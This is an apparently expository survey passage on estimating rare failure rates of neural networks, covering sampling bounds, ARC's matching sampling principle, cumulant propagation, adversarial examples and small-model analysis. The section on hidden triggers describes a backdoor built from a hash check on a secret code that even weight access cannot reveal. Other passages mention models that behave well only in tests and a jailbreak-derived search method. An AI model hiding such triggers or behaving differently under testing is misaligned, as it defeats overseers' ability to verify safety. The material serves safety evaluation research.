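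The failure rate is no easier to compute. If all 2^200 inputs are equally likely, p is the number of solutions divided by 2^200, so computing it exactly requires counting the solutions. We could use even an estimate that is always within a factor of two to determine whether a solution exists, because it would have to be 0 if there were none and positive otherwise. But random sampling easily estimates p to within an absolute error of 0.01 for this or any other network.

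*The Alignment Trap*, a 2025 preprint, claims that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, even if the verifier tolerates some error. (The standard coNP-complete problem is to show that a logic puzzle has no solution.) The puzzle construction supports this claim for a uniform guarantee on networks in general. It still does if the verifier tolerates small errors in the output's value, because the network always returns exactly 0 or 1. But the claim fails if the verifier tolerates a certain failure rate and can leave borderline cases undecided. With 473 random tests and one allowed failure, a tester can usually tell a model that fails on 0.1% of inputs from one that fails on more than 1%, whatever the network computes. Such testing becomes impractical only when the tolerated failure rate, p0, is tiny.

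These theorems also concern the hardest networks of each size, and many real networks are easier to analyze. Reluplex settled several questions about aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 units, even though their units can each be on or off, which gives 2^300 possible patterns.

### Proving most inputs safe

A proof that covers most of the inputs can replace most of the tests. Suppose a developer proves that a model never fails outside some region R, and that the input distribution gives R a probability of w. If p_R is the failure rate inside R, the overall failure rate is

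p = w · p_R.

To show that p is at most p0, the developer has to show that p_R is at most p0/w. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 3w/p0 clean tests with inputs from R, compared with 3/p0 for the whole input space. For p0 = 10^-9 and w = 10^-4, the number of tests falls from 3 billion to 300,000. If w is no larger than p0, the developer doesn't need any tests. The confidence is still 95%, because a correct proof adds no chance of error.

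*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* derives this saving and presents a tool, DiSE, that combines proofs with sampling. In one example, a safety monitor reads a whole number that is usually small. It can fail only if the number is at least 50, which has a probability of 0.0057. A single call to an automatic solver proves the smaller numbers safe. The solver can't handle the condition that decides the remaining cases, so DiSE samples only numbers from 50 upwards, and each of these tests is worth about 175 ordinary ones. At every step, DiSE compares how much another proof attempt and another batch of tests would reduce the uncertainty, relative to the computation each requires.

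On a program whose condition of interest holds for 0.67% of inputs, DiSE needed about 520 runs to tell whether the rate was above or below a threshold, even a very close one. Plain sampling couldn't decide within 200,000 runs when the gap between the rate and the threshold was 0.0005 or less. On 126 C programs from a verification competition, DiSE found the exact rate for 59, which sampling can never do. But plain sampling had a smaller median margin of error, 0.0005 compared with 0.003 for DiSE.

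The saving from 3/p0 to 3w/p0 is a calculation, not an experimental result. The experiments in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* cover only integer programs and C code, not neural networks. DiSE also assumes that the input coordinates are independent integers.

The method could take much more computation when a network's input has many dimensions. Suppose a verifier can prove a network safe on any box that spans half the range of each coordinate, which is a generous assumption. If the inputs are spread evenly over 10 coordinates, 1,024 such boxes cover all of them. With 100 coordinates it takes 2^100, or about 10^30, and leaving out one input in 10,000 hardly reduces that number. Fewer boxes are needed if many coordinates don't affect the result, because each box can then span the whole range of those coordinates.

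The tester also needs inputs from the unproved region. DiSE can generate them directly because it assumes independent coordinates. A tester with a log of real prompts would have to sort through about 3 billion prompts to find 300,000 in a region of probability 10^-4, but would have to run the model only on those 300,000.

### Three conditions of one in a million

If a proof is out of reach, a developer may still be able to calculate p approximately from the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the idea with an example. (The Center is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.) A detector marks a model's output as catastrophic if it meets three conditions at once. By studying the detector, the model and the input distribution, the developer finds out what the conditions are and that they are independent. If each holds for one input in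 a million, the failure rate is

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

Plain testing would take about 10^18 runs to find one failure. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million runs for a rough estimate. An estimate within 10% at 95% confidence would take about 1.2 billion runs this way, compared with 4 × 10^20 by plain testing.

The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose that when one condition holds, each of the others holds one time in a thousand instead of one time in a million. The true failure rate is then 10^-12, a million times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to engineers' assumption that backup programs would fail independently. The Alignment Research Center, however, wants to derive independence from the model's structure instead of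 inferring it from the absence of joint failures.

Estimates this low could help with models that behave well only in tests. Wu and Hilton suggest making the test distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. The ratio B in the transfer rule is then finite but may be enormous. If B is 10^12, showing that the deployment failure rate is at most 1% requires bounding the test failure rate by 10^-14, which would take 300 trillion tests without a failure. Failure would also have to be defined so strictly that a model without this problem could never meet the definition by accident.

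### Rare outputs of small transformers

The first experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers. For each of eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, Wu and Hilton picked 256 tokens that the model produces with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method had to estimate these probabilities from at most 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero.

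Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that use the model's gradients to find promising inputs. One calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the target token's score on average, draws new inputs in which the helpful tokens are more common, and repeats. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high score for the target. It can therefore find combinations of tokens, for example if the model produces the target only when the last two tokens are the same. Wu and Hilton adapted this second method from one for finding prompts that break a model's safety training.

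The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the 512 numbers from which the model calculates its output scores.

1. Run the model on random inputs and record these numbers as a vector for each input.
2. Choose a direction that matters for the target token. Split each vector into a part along that direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated across the sample.
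3. Treat the two parts as independent and combine every first part with every remainder. From 65,536 runs this gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors.
4. Return the share of artificial vectors that would make the model produce the target. Sorting the first parts makes it possible to count them without checking each one.

The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates the probability that the gap closes.

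Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the bell curve method. The bell curve method was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the simpler one did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

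This ranking relies on adjusted estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero, which has an infinite loss under Wu and Hilton's measure, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu point out that a tester wouldn't know those probabilities in practice. They compared the methods without the adjustment and added their own, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal vectors instead of its prompts.

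In their comparison, importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never did, but it overestimated rare probabilities because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. The new method came closest to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. It had the lowest loss on two of the three models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. In a safety test, an estimate that is too high is usually less harmful than an estimate of zero.

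All these experiments concern a single output token and inputs whose tokens are independent. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token, and that the behaviour people worry about involves long answers or actions.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more definite goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture about every kind of network, and indeed every kind of program. It holds that for any setting of the weights there is an explanation of the network's structure, of about the same length as the weights or shorter. An estimator that receives the weights and the explanation can then calculate the network's average output, for any ε, in a way that meets three conditions:

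1. It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve on average.
3. It is mechanistic.

The second condition applies to the average error over many related questions about the same network, because with only one question, the explanation could contain the answer.

The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the structure of the network, whereas sampling relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Suppose an analysis of a network with 100-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. The mechanistic estimate should be 100/2^100, or about 10^-28, because the analysis gives no reason to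 expect the other inputs to behave like the tested ones. If a 1 stands for a failure, this estimate would be disastrously low. The Center expects there to be a short explanation whenever a network always returns 1, but a developer who doesn't have that explanation would be far better off sampling.

The argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause in the structure. Suppose a rough analysis predicts that a circuit returns 1 on half of its inputs, but the true share is 49%. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 samples. The circuit may use the same input bits in several places, and the explanation can include that fact. Or only the first 10 bits may matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation can specify the 10 bits, and the estimator checks all the combinations.

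The same example shows why the principle is limited to matching sampling. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and assume the rest are evenly split. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. The Center hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, because they have more structure.

Someone would also have to find the explanation. Under a more practical version of the conjecture, a second process could build it up during training, roughly doubling the compute needed to produce a model.

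### Following a distribution through the layers

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one kind of multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Their networks have n inputs, n units in each hidden layer and n outputs. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output without running it.

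Their method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the distribution by its cumulants and passes this summary from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the means of the units, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. With cumulants up to order two, the method works as follows.

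1. Start with the inputs, which all have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance with each other.
2. Apply the layer's weight matrix W. If the means form a vector μ and the covariances a matrix Σ, the new ones are Wμ and WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat the results as normally distributed, and calculate each unit's mean and variance after the ReLU. For a unit with mean 0 and variance 1 before the ReLU, they are 0.399 and 0.341.
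4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of different units by the probability that the first is positive and the probability that the second is. If both have mean 0, a covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer. Then apply the last weight matrix and return the means.

Step 4 approximates the ReLU with a straight line. If the two units in the example are jointly normal with variance 1, the exact covariance is 0.0258. Step 3 is also approximate after the first layer, because the ReLU turns a normal distribution into a lopsided one. But each unit in the next layer sums contributions from n units, and a sum of many small contributions is close to normal.

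These errors shrink as the network's width, n, grows. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where K is the highest order of cumulant in the summary. A larger K requires more computation, since 256 units have about 17 million third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store them that reduces the running time by a factor of about n.

The separate treatment of variances in step 3 proved essential. The straight-line approximation works for two different units because their covariance is small in a wide network. It would leave an error that doesn't shrink with width if it were applied to a single unit's variance, which isn't small. When the researchers removed the separate treatment and a related correction, the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

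For a fixed number of layers, they prove that the algorithm reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof requires ε to be at most about 1/n and covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. The advantage over sampling grows with n, which is also the number of inputs, because cumulant propagation benefits from having more units to average over.

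### Four hidden layers and 256 units

The main experiment used ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion random inputs through each of five networks to get reference values. Their best algorithms beat sampling, usually by a factor of 10 to 100, at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms in some cases reached the same squared error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

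The algorithms' advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. It was a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight the algorithms did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithms' squared error grows like (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, whereas sampling's error doesn't depend on depth. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

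To study rare events, the researchers replaced the last activation function with a threshold that returns 1 if a unit's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then a small probability, like a failure rate. They compared a version of the method that used third-order cumulants against 5,695 random samples, which took about the same amount of arithmetic.

For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, a hundred times below 1/5,695, the algorithm had a relative error under 30%. Sampling has a relative error of about 1,000% at this level, because most samples contain no event and the rest give an estimate at least a hundred times too high. It would need over six million runs to reduce its error to 30%. The algorithm was more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the probability fell to about 1 in 57 million, almost 10,000 times below 1/5,695.

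### The guess of zero

Squared error is a poor measure of accuracy for such small probabilities. If p is 10^-9, a tester who always answers zero has a squared error of only 10^-18. The expected squared error of an estimate from n random samples is about p/n, which is larger than 10^-18 until n reaches a billion. For any number of runs below a billion, the tester therefore meets the accuracy requirement of the matching sampling principle while declaring every model safe. Meeting that requirement is no evidence that a method can detect rare failures.

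The relative error of under 30% at 1 in 570,000 is better evidence, but it is an average over random networks and doesn't provide the one-sided bound a certifier needs.

The average error limits how many networks can have a large error. If the root-mean-square error is 30% of the true probability, at most 5% of the networks can be off by more than about 134%. But this 5% is a share of randomly generated networks, and a developer can't treat one trained network as a random draw from the distribution that Wu and colleagues used. The zero-failure rule, by contrast, holds for any fixed model, however its developer produced it.

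### From random weights to trained ones

Training can produce structure that a low-order summary leaves out. The spike network of Berner and colleagues is an extreme case. Its output is positive only if the input is close to a certain point in every coordinate, while third-order cumulants describe how at most three units vary together. According to the Alignment Research Center, particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, and the estimator would have to track them.

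The Alignment Research Center expects the estimator to need "advice" that identifies the important cumulants. A second algorithm would update this advice at each training step. One idea is to describe the weights as random draws from a more structured distribution. In 2025 the Center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, but it hadn't solved that case.

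In a small experiment in the 2026 work, Wu and colleagues trained a network with layers of 8 units to imitate a random one with layers of 16. They calculated the average difference between the two networks with cumulant propagation, instead of measuring it on random inputs, and adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as the weights move away from their random starting values.

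If the method worked throughout training, developers could use it to reduce the probability of dangerous behaviour as well as to estimate it. Ordinary training can't respond to an event that never occurs in its samples, but training could still lower the event's calculated probability, because that probability changes a little with every change to the weights.

### Weights that hide a trigger

Internal analysis has an advantage when no tester can produce a failing input. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Testers can't trigger the failure, but an analyst might find the check for those factors in the weights. Wu and Hilton make a similar point about SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits called a hash. Finding an input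 with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input has that hash is easy to estimate, at about 2^-256.

Someone can use the same function to hide a failure from the analyst. Suppose a network reads the first 128 bits of its input as a code, computes the code's hash, and fails if the result equals a number z stored in its weights. If z is random, almost certainly no code has this hash, and the failure rate is zero. If z is the hash of a secret code, the network fails whenever that code appears. The two networks differ only in z, which looks random in both. As far as anyone knows, even an analyst with full access to the weights can tell them apart only by searching through the 2^128 possible codes.

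This is consistent with the matching sampling principle, which requires only that the estimator do as well as sampling. If all codes are equally likely, sampling would also take about 2^128 runs to find the failure. But having the weights doesn't always help a tester find a failure. Meanwhile, anyone who knows the code can make the model fail every time. Srivastava's model with a secret key poses the same danger to a tester who sees only outputs.

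The Center argues that the explanation should come from the process that produced the weights. Whoever put z into the network had to start from the secret code, so a full record of that process would contain that code. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that an estimator for networks chosen by an adversary would need access to how the adversary chose them. A developer can keep such a record for its own training runs, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights has none, and an adversary could supply a false one.

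The Alignment Research Center doesn't require the estimator to check its explanation. It argues that this is acceptable when a trusted process produces the explanation during training, because the accuracy guarantee then covers both together. A version with checkable explanations would multiply the time the estimator is allowed by the size of the network's description. For a model with a billion weights, that is at least a billion times as much computation, which the Center doesn't expect to be feasible.

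A hash check is unlikely to arise by accident. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a code that is almost right produces a completely different hash, so there is no signal to guide those steps. The danger comes from people who can edit the weights directly or tamper with training.

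## Whether trained networks meet the conditions for tractability

The exponential lower bounds apply to the hardest function in a class, such as a network with a spike between the test points. If training never produces such functions, a tester may need far fewer tests than these bounds. The theorems that avoid the curse of dimensionality all assume some structure in the function, and the table lists the four kinds that matter most here.

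| Condition | What the theorems assume | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | The output changes slowly when the input does | The fastest change anywhere in the region of interest, with a proof that no faster one exists |
| Fading influence | Most coordinates hardly matter | The effect of each coordinate, for larger and larger inputs |
| Low effective dimension | A few coordinates, or small groups of them, cause nearly all the variation | How much of the failure indicator's variation comes from groups of each size |
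| Small norm | The function belongs to a suitable space, and its norm stays moderate as d grows | An upper bound on the norm, calculated from the trained weights |

Smoothness alone doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality, but most of the other theorems build on it. Tests can't confirm any of the four conditions because they can miss a spike, but someone who has the weights may be able to.

### Adversarial examples and smoothness

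An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too little for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with d = 3,072. A standard network classifies 94.78% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to zero when an attacker can change each brightness value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range.

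Such a network often gives the right class a probability of at least 95%. If the attack changes the predicted class, the right class's probability has fallen to 50% or less. A drop of at least 0.45 over a distance of 0.031 is a slope of at least 14, while the Lipschitz functions in the earlier table have a slope of at most 1. In 3,072 dimensions, raising the slope from 1 to 14 multiplies the number of fixed test points needed by 14^3072, or about 10^3,500.

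An adversarial example proves that a network's output changes quickly near that input. Developers can train networks to resist attacks, and one of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested withstood them on 71% of images. That figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed on some of those images, so it doesn't prove that the output changes slowly near them.

Adversarial examples are a problem for the uniform guarantee and for using smoothness to reduce the number of tests. They don't make it harder to measure the standard network's failure rate on ordinary images, which is 5.22%.

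In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke published a theoretical reason to expect fast changes, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. A network can usually fit N training examples with about N parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about N·d. More precisely, if a network has P parameters, its slope is at least about

√(N·d/P),

leaving out constants and logarithms, and with distances scaled so that typical inputs have length 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a smooth fit would take about 154 million parameters, and a network with 1.5 million would have a slope of at least about 10.

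The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits them with an error below the noise level. It also assumes that the inputs spread out in all d directions. If images vary mainly in a few directions, a smooth fit may need far fewer parameters. The bound is only a minimum for a smooth fit, and the output of a network with enough parameters can still change quickly as its input changes.

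### Twenty dimensions or three thousand

Natural images do vary in few directions. Salvatore and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances of a set of images along its principal directions, the ratio is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …).

This measure of dimension equals 20 if the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others. It is about 10 for the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class. A second method, which compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives about 20.

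They then examined all the images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, including images that no camera would produce. They found examples by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the probability passed 90%. For the standard network, the participation ratio of these images was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and nearly all of them look like noise to people. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, the ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was no lower for "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters.

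A safer reading of Salvatore and colleagues' results is that every class has confident examples close to almost any image. They conclude that each class fills nearly all of image space, but this can't be true of volume. The ten regions don't overlap, because an image can't have a probability above 90% for two classes at once. The participation ratio measures how many directions a set extends in, so a thin thread winding evenly through the whole cube would also score close to 3,072. The search also starts from noise and stops as soon as it reaches a class's region, so it finds the parts of that region closest to noise.

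Across 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional regions were easier to attack and had regions closer to random noise. To explain why, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. But an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only 3, so the ellipsoid alone doesn't explain why the attacks succeed. The distances measured in the networks are better evidence, because they fall towards zero for the most vulnerable networks.

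Ten to twenty is the dimension of the data, and 3,060 is the dimension of the set of images that a network is confident about, so neither is the dimension of the failure set. If calling noise a cat counts as a failure, most of the confident region consists of failures, but hardly any of them would appear among real photographs. To estimate the dimension of the failures that users encounter, a developer could collect real images that the network gets wrong and apply the same two methods to them. This takes hundreds of failures, which are practical to collect at a failure rate of 5% but hardly at one in a million.

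Even with only 20 dimensions, smoothness alone wouldn't keep the number of tests manageable, as the test counts for Lipschitz functions show. The tester would also have to know which 20 directions to use, and an attacker wouldn't stay within them.

### Which coordinates matter

The weighted spaces of Sloan and Woźniakowski require coordinates that can be ranked by importance, as the months can in the mortgage example. Pixels can't be ranked this way, because a cat can appear anywhere in a picture. A developer could instead rank the principal directions of natural images by how much the images vary along them.

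The network doesn't seem to follow that ranking. Salvatore and colleagues found that the principal directions of the confident regions matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. This suggests the network responds strongly to directions in which real images hardly vary. A direct test would change natural images along each direction by a typical amount, record the effect on the output, and repeat at higher resolutions. The condition would be plausible if the total effect levelled off as the number of pixels grew.

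Low effective dimension is a weaker requirement, because every coordinate may matter as long as the coordinates don't interact in large groups. The usual measure is the mean dimension. Any finite-variance function of independent coordinates splits into effects of single coordinates, joint effects of pairs, joint effects of three, and so on. The mean dimension is the average size of these groups, weighted by the variance each contributes. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) explains that it is 1 for a sum of one-variable functions and d for a pure joint effect of all d coordinates. A tester can estimate the mean dimension by changing one coordinate at a time, and the same paper applies the measure to a classifier of 784-pixel digit images.

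Pixels in real images aren't independent, so *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn and Feinauer, 2022) adds a layer in front of the trained network. The layer converts uncorrelated combinations of pixels back into an image, so the researchers can vary one combination at a time without retraining the network. They used this method to compare how strongly inputs interact in three widely used types of image classifier. But uncorrelated combinations can still depend on each other, so the layer doesn't fully solve the problem.

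A network's scores can have a low mean dimension even when its failures have a high one. Suppose an input has 30 yes-or-no coordinates, each "yes" half the time, and a risk score counts the yeses. The score is a sum of the coordinates, so its mean dimension is 1. If the model fails only when all 30 are "yes", the failure rate is about one in a billion and the failure indicator has a mean dimension of 15.

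Suppose a tester takes a random failing input and redraws its coordinates one at a time, keeping the others fixed. When p is small, the mean dimension of the failure indicator is approximately the expected number of coordinates for which the redraw makes the failure go away. In the example, each of the 30 coordinates has a one in two chance of doing so, which gives 15. A tester can measure this once they have enough failing inputs.

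### Barron functions

Andrew Barron described a class of functions that networks with one hidden layer can approximate well in any dimension. A Barron function is a combination of waves,

f(x) = ∫ F(ξ) e^(2πi⟨x, ξ⟩) dξ,

where ξ is the frequency and F(ξ) the amplitude of each wave. Its norm is the smallest possible value of ∫ (1 + |ξ|) |F(ξ)| dξ, so fast waves count for more. Barron proved that some network with k hidden units has a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times the norm divided by √k. The rate doesn't depend on d.

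The existence of a good network doesn't help a tester who can't find it. Voigtlaender (2022), in *L^p sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, worked out how well anyone can reconstruct a Barron function from n values, with the best choice of points and the best method. Apart from logarithms, the smallest possible error is proportional to

- n^(−1/2 − 1/d) in mean square, and
- n^(−1/d) at the worst input.

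For d = 3,072, reducing the mean-square error tenfold takes just under 100 times as many values, while reducing the largest error tenfold takes 10^3,072 times as many. The lower bounds also hold for randomised methods.

The worst input is so much harder because a small norm doesn't exclude spikes. By the formula above, a bell-shaped bump in 3,072 dimensions with height 1 and standard deviation 0.1 has a norm of only about 89. Random points in the cube are typically more than 20 away from the bump's centre, and at that distance the bump is practically zero. A tester who knew the norm was at most 100 still couldn't rule out such a bump.

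Voigtlaender points out that the number of bits needed to describe a Barron function accurately at every input doesn't suffer from the curse of dimensionality, but the number of function values needed to reconstruct it that accurately does. Testing a Barron function at separate inputs is therefore a poor way to identify it.

The mean-square result also has limits. Voigtlaender didn't study how the constants grow with d, so the good rate may begin only after an enormous number of tests. The method has to be nonlinear, because linear methods suffer from the curse of dimensionality even in mean square. The test points are also chosen as part of the method, and Voigtlaender leaves open whether random points would work as well.

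Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, argues that Barron functions avoid the curse by being very smooth in a less familiar sense. By a common rule of thumb, the error of an approximation with k terms falls like k^(−s/d), where s is the number of derivatives the function has and d is the input dimension. An error that falls like k^(−1/2) would then require about d/2 derivatives. Barron functions can have far fewer, which is why people say they escape the curse. Schavemaker defines another kind of smoothness, suited to networks with one hidden layer, and proves that all Barron functions have it.

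A network's score might be a Barron function, but a failure indicator isn't, because Barron functions are continuous and the indicator jumps between 0 and 1. For a network with one hidden layer, a developer can easily bound a related norm by multiplying the sizes of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adding up the products. For a deep network, the developer would first have to prove that the output belongs to the class. In both cases, the developer would have to check that the norm stays moderate as the input dimension grows.

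### Boxes in up to 30 dimensions

Structure in the failure set could also help. If the acceptable inputs form a few large boxes, a tester can learn the boxes from examples. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called RF-ProVe that does this.

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and mark each output as acceptable or not.
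2. Train many small decision trees on the results. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes by asking questions such as "is coordinate 7 above 0.4?"
3. Keep the boxes that contain only acceptable examples.
4. Draw fresh random inputs from each box that has too few examples, and discard the box if any of them fails.

The last step applies the zero-failure rule to each box separately. Showing with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of a box fails takes 1,379 tests with no failures.

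Marzari and colleagues tested RF-ProVe on synthetic problems with 2 to 30 input dimensions, each with 20,000 training examples. The boxes covered more than 75% of the safe region in every case, and less than 5% of the covered area was unsafe. The number of boxes grew roughly with the logarithm of the dimension. On a simulated aircraft task with fewer dimensions, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the target region with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. A tool that gives strict proofs covered 79% of the same region with 1,002 boxes in about 11 minutes.

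The theory behind the tool doesn't explain these results. It guarantees a coverage of ((k − 2)/k)^d in d dimensions, where k is the width of the true safe boxes relative to the finest detail the trees can resolve. To guarantee 75% coverage in 30 dimensions, k has to be at least 210 and the number of training examples has to exceed 200 × 210^30, or about 10^72, but the experiment used 20,000.

The method probably worked because the synthetic problems were simple. Marzari and colleagues use trees at most five splits deep, so each box restricts at most five of the 30 coordinates. A box that halves the range of each of five coordinates contains about 625 of the 20,000 examples, while one that halves all 30 would almost certainly contain none. High coverage with such trees therefore means that most safe inputs could be identified as safe from a few coordinates.

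This is weak evidence about inputs with thousands of dimensions. Marzari and colleagues left out image data because, they argued, boxes of pixels mean little for safety and the competing tools already struggled with smaller problems. On a photograph, a box that fixes five pixels and leaves thousands free would contain mostly noise, and adversarial examples show that tiny changes spread over all the pixels can alter the result. A tester could settle the question for a particular network by running the same procedure at increasing input resolutions and checking whether coverage collapses.

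An error of up to 5% is also far above the failure rates that take many tests to certify. A tester who wants to certify a failure rate of 10^-9 can't skip a box just because at most 5% of it fails.

### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Structure in a network is useful to a developer who has the weights if it allows a better estimate than sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for such structure in very small trained models. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

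The version for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. ARC derived this rate from the weights. The network compares its scores for the two positions, and the gap between them is a weighted difference of the two inputs. The coefficients depend on where the input lies. In some regions they are equal only to within one part in 2^11, so the network errs in a thin wedge where the two numbers are almost the same. The wedge takes up about one part in 2π × 2^11 of the input space, which gives the one-in-13,000 rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while estimating the rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

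For lists of three numbers, the model has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would be wasteful even for a model this small, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to combine regions. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

The approach fails on the 432-parameter model, which takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. ARC could also build a better network by hand on the same principle, with 22 units and 99% accuracy. But the trained model's other 11 units have denser connections, and small errors in the analysis add up. ARC has no estimate of this model's accuracy that competes with sampling, and says that producing one would be a major research breakthrough.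 Testing about 7,800 random lists is enough to measure the error rate to within 10% of its value.

Here the input was only ten numbers, but this low dimension didn't help. ARC could recognise some of the model's structure but couldn't use it to produce a numerical estimate. ARC proposes testing an estimate by adding noise to the weights many times and comparing the estimate's average squared error with that of sampling, using the same amount of compute for both.

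ARC has made more progress on much larger networks that are only partly trained, those with a very wide random hidden layer and a trained output layer. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work for them, so it approximates the network by a polynomial and calculates the average from the coefficients. As long as the equivalent number of samples is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, the explanation that accompanies the weights can hold all the coefficients needed, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. The average is then an infinite sum of products of coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate this sum in the time available. For smaller but still large layers, ARC was still looking for a faster method when it described this work in 2025. It had not yet considered deeper networks or networks with both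 layers trained.

### Text

A tester must choose a distance between prompts before applying the smoothness theorems to them. The simplest is the share of token positions at which two prompts differ. We can turn any failing prompt into any safe one of the same length by replacing one token at a time, and at least one replacement must change the result. For prompts of 100 tokens, the failure indicator therefore has a maximum slope of 100 in every model that fails on some prompts and not on others. Since this slope is the same for good and bad models, it can't be used to tell them apart, although the slope of a score such as the probability of a harmful answer might be informative.

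Distance between prompts could also be based on the lists of numbers by which a language model represents its tokens. Distances would then depend on the model, and the dimension would rise. With 512 numbers per token, a prompt of 100 tokens has 51,200 coordinates. A distance that reflects meaning would be more intuitive, but the distance between a request in cipher and the same request in plain English would then be zero, even though the assistant that fails on requests in cipher refuses one and answers the other.

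Whichever distance a tester chooses, they would replace parts of many prompts, record how far each change moves the prompt and how much it changes the score, and look for the largest change in score relative to distance. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that the result would be as bad as for images. They conjecture that for any given next token, there are probably exponentially many meaningless sequences after which a language model would assign that token a high probability, but they haven't tested this.

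Mean dimension avoids the problem, because redrawing a token doesn't require a distance. It does require the tokens to be independent. They are independent in the artificial inputs that Wu and Hilton used, so a tester could measure mean dimension on those inputs. In real prompts, each word depends on the others, and randomly redrawing one usually produces nonsense.

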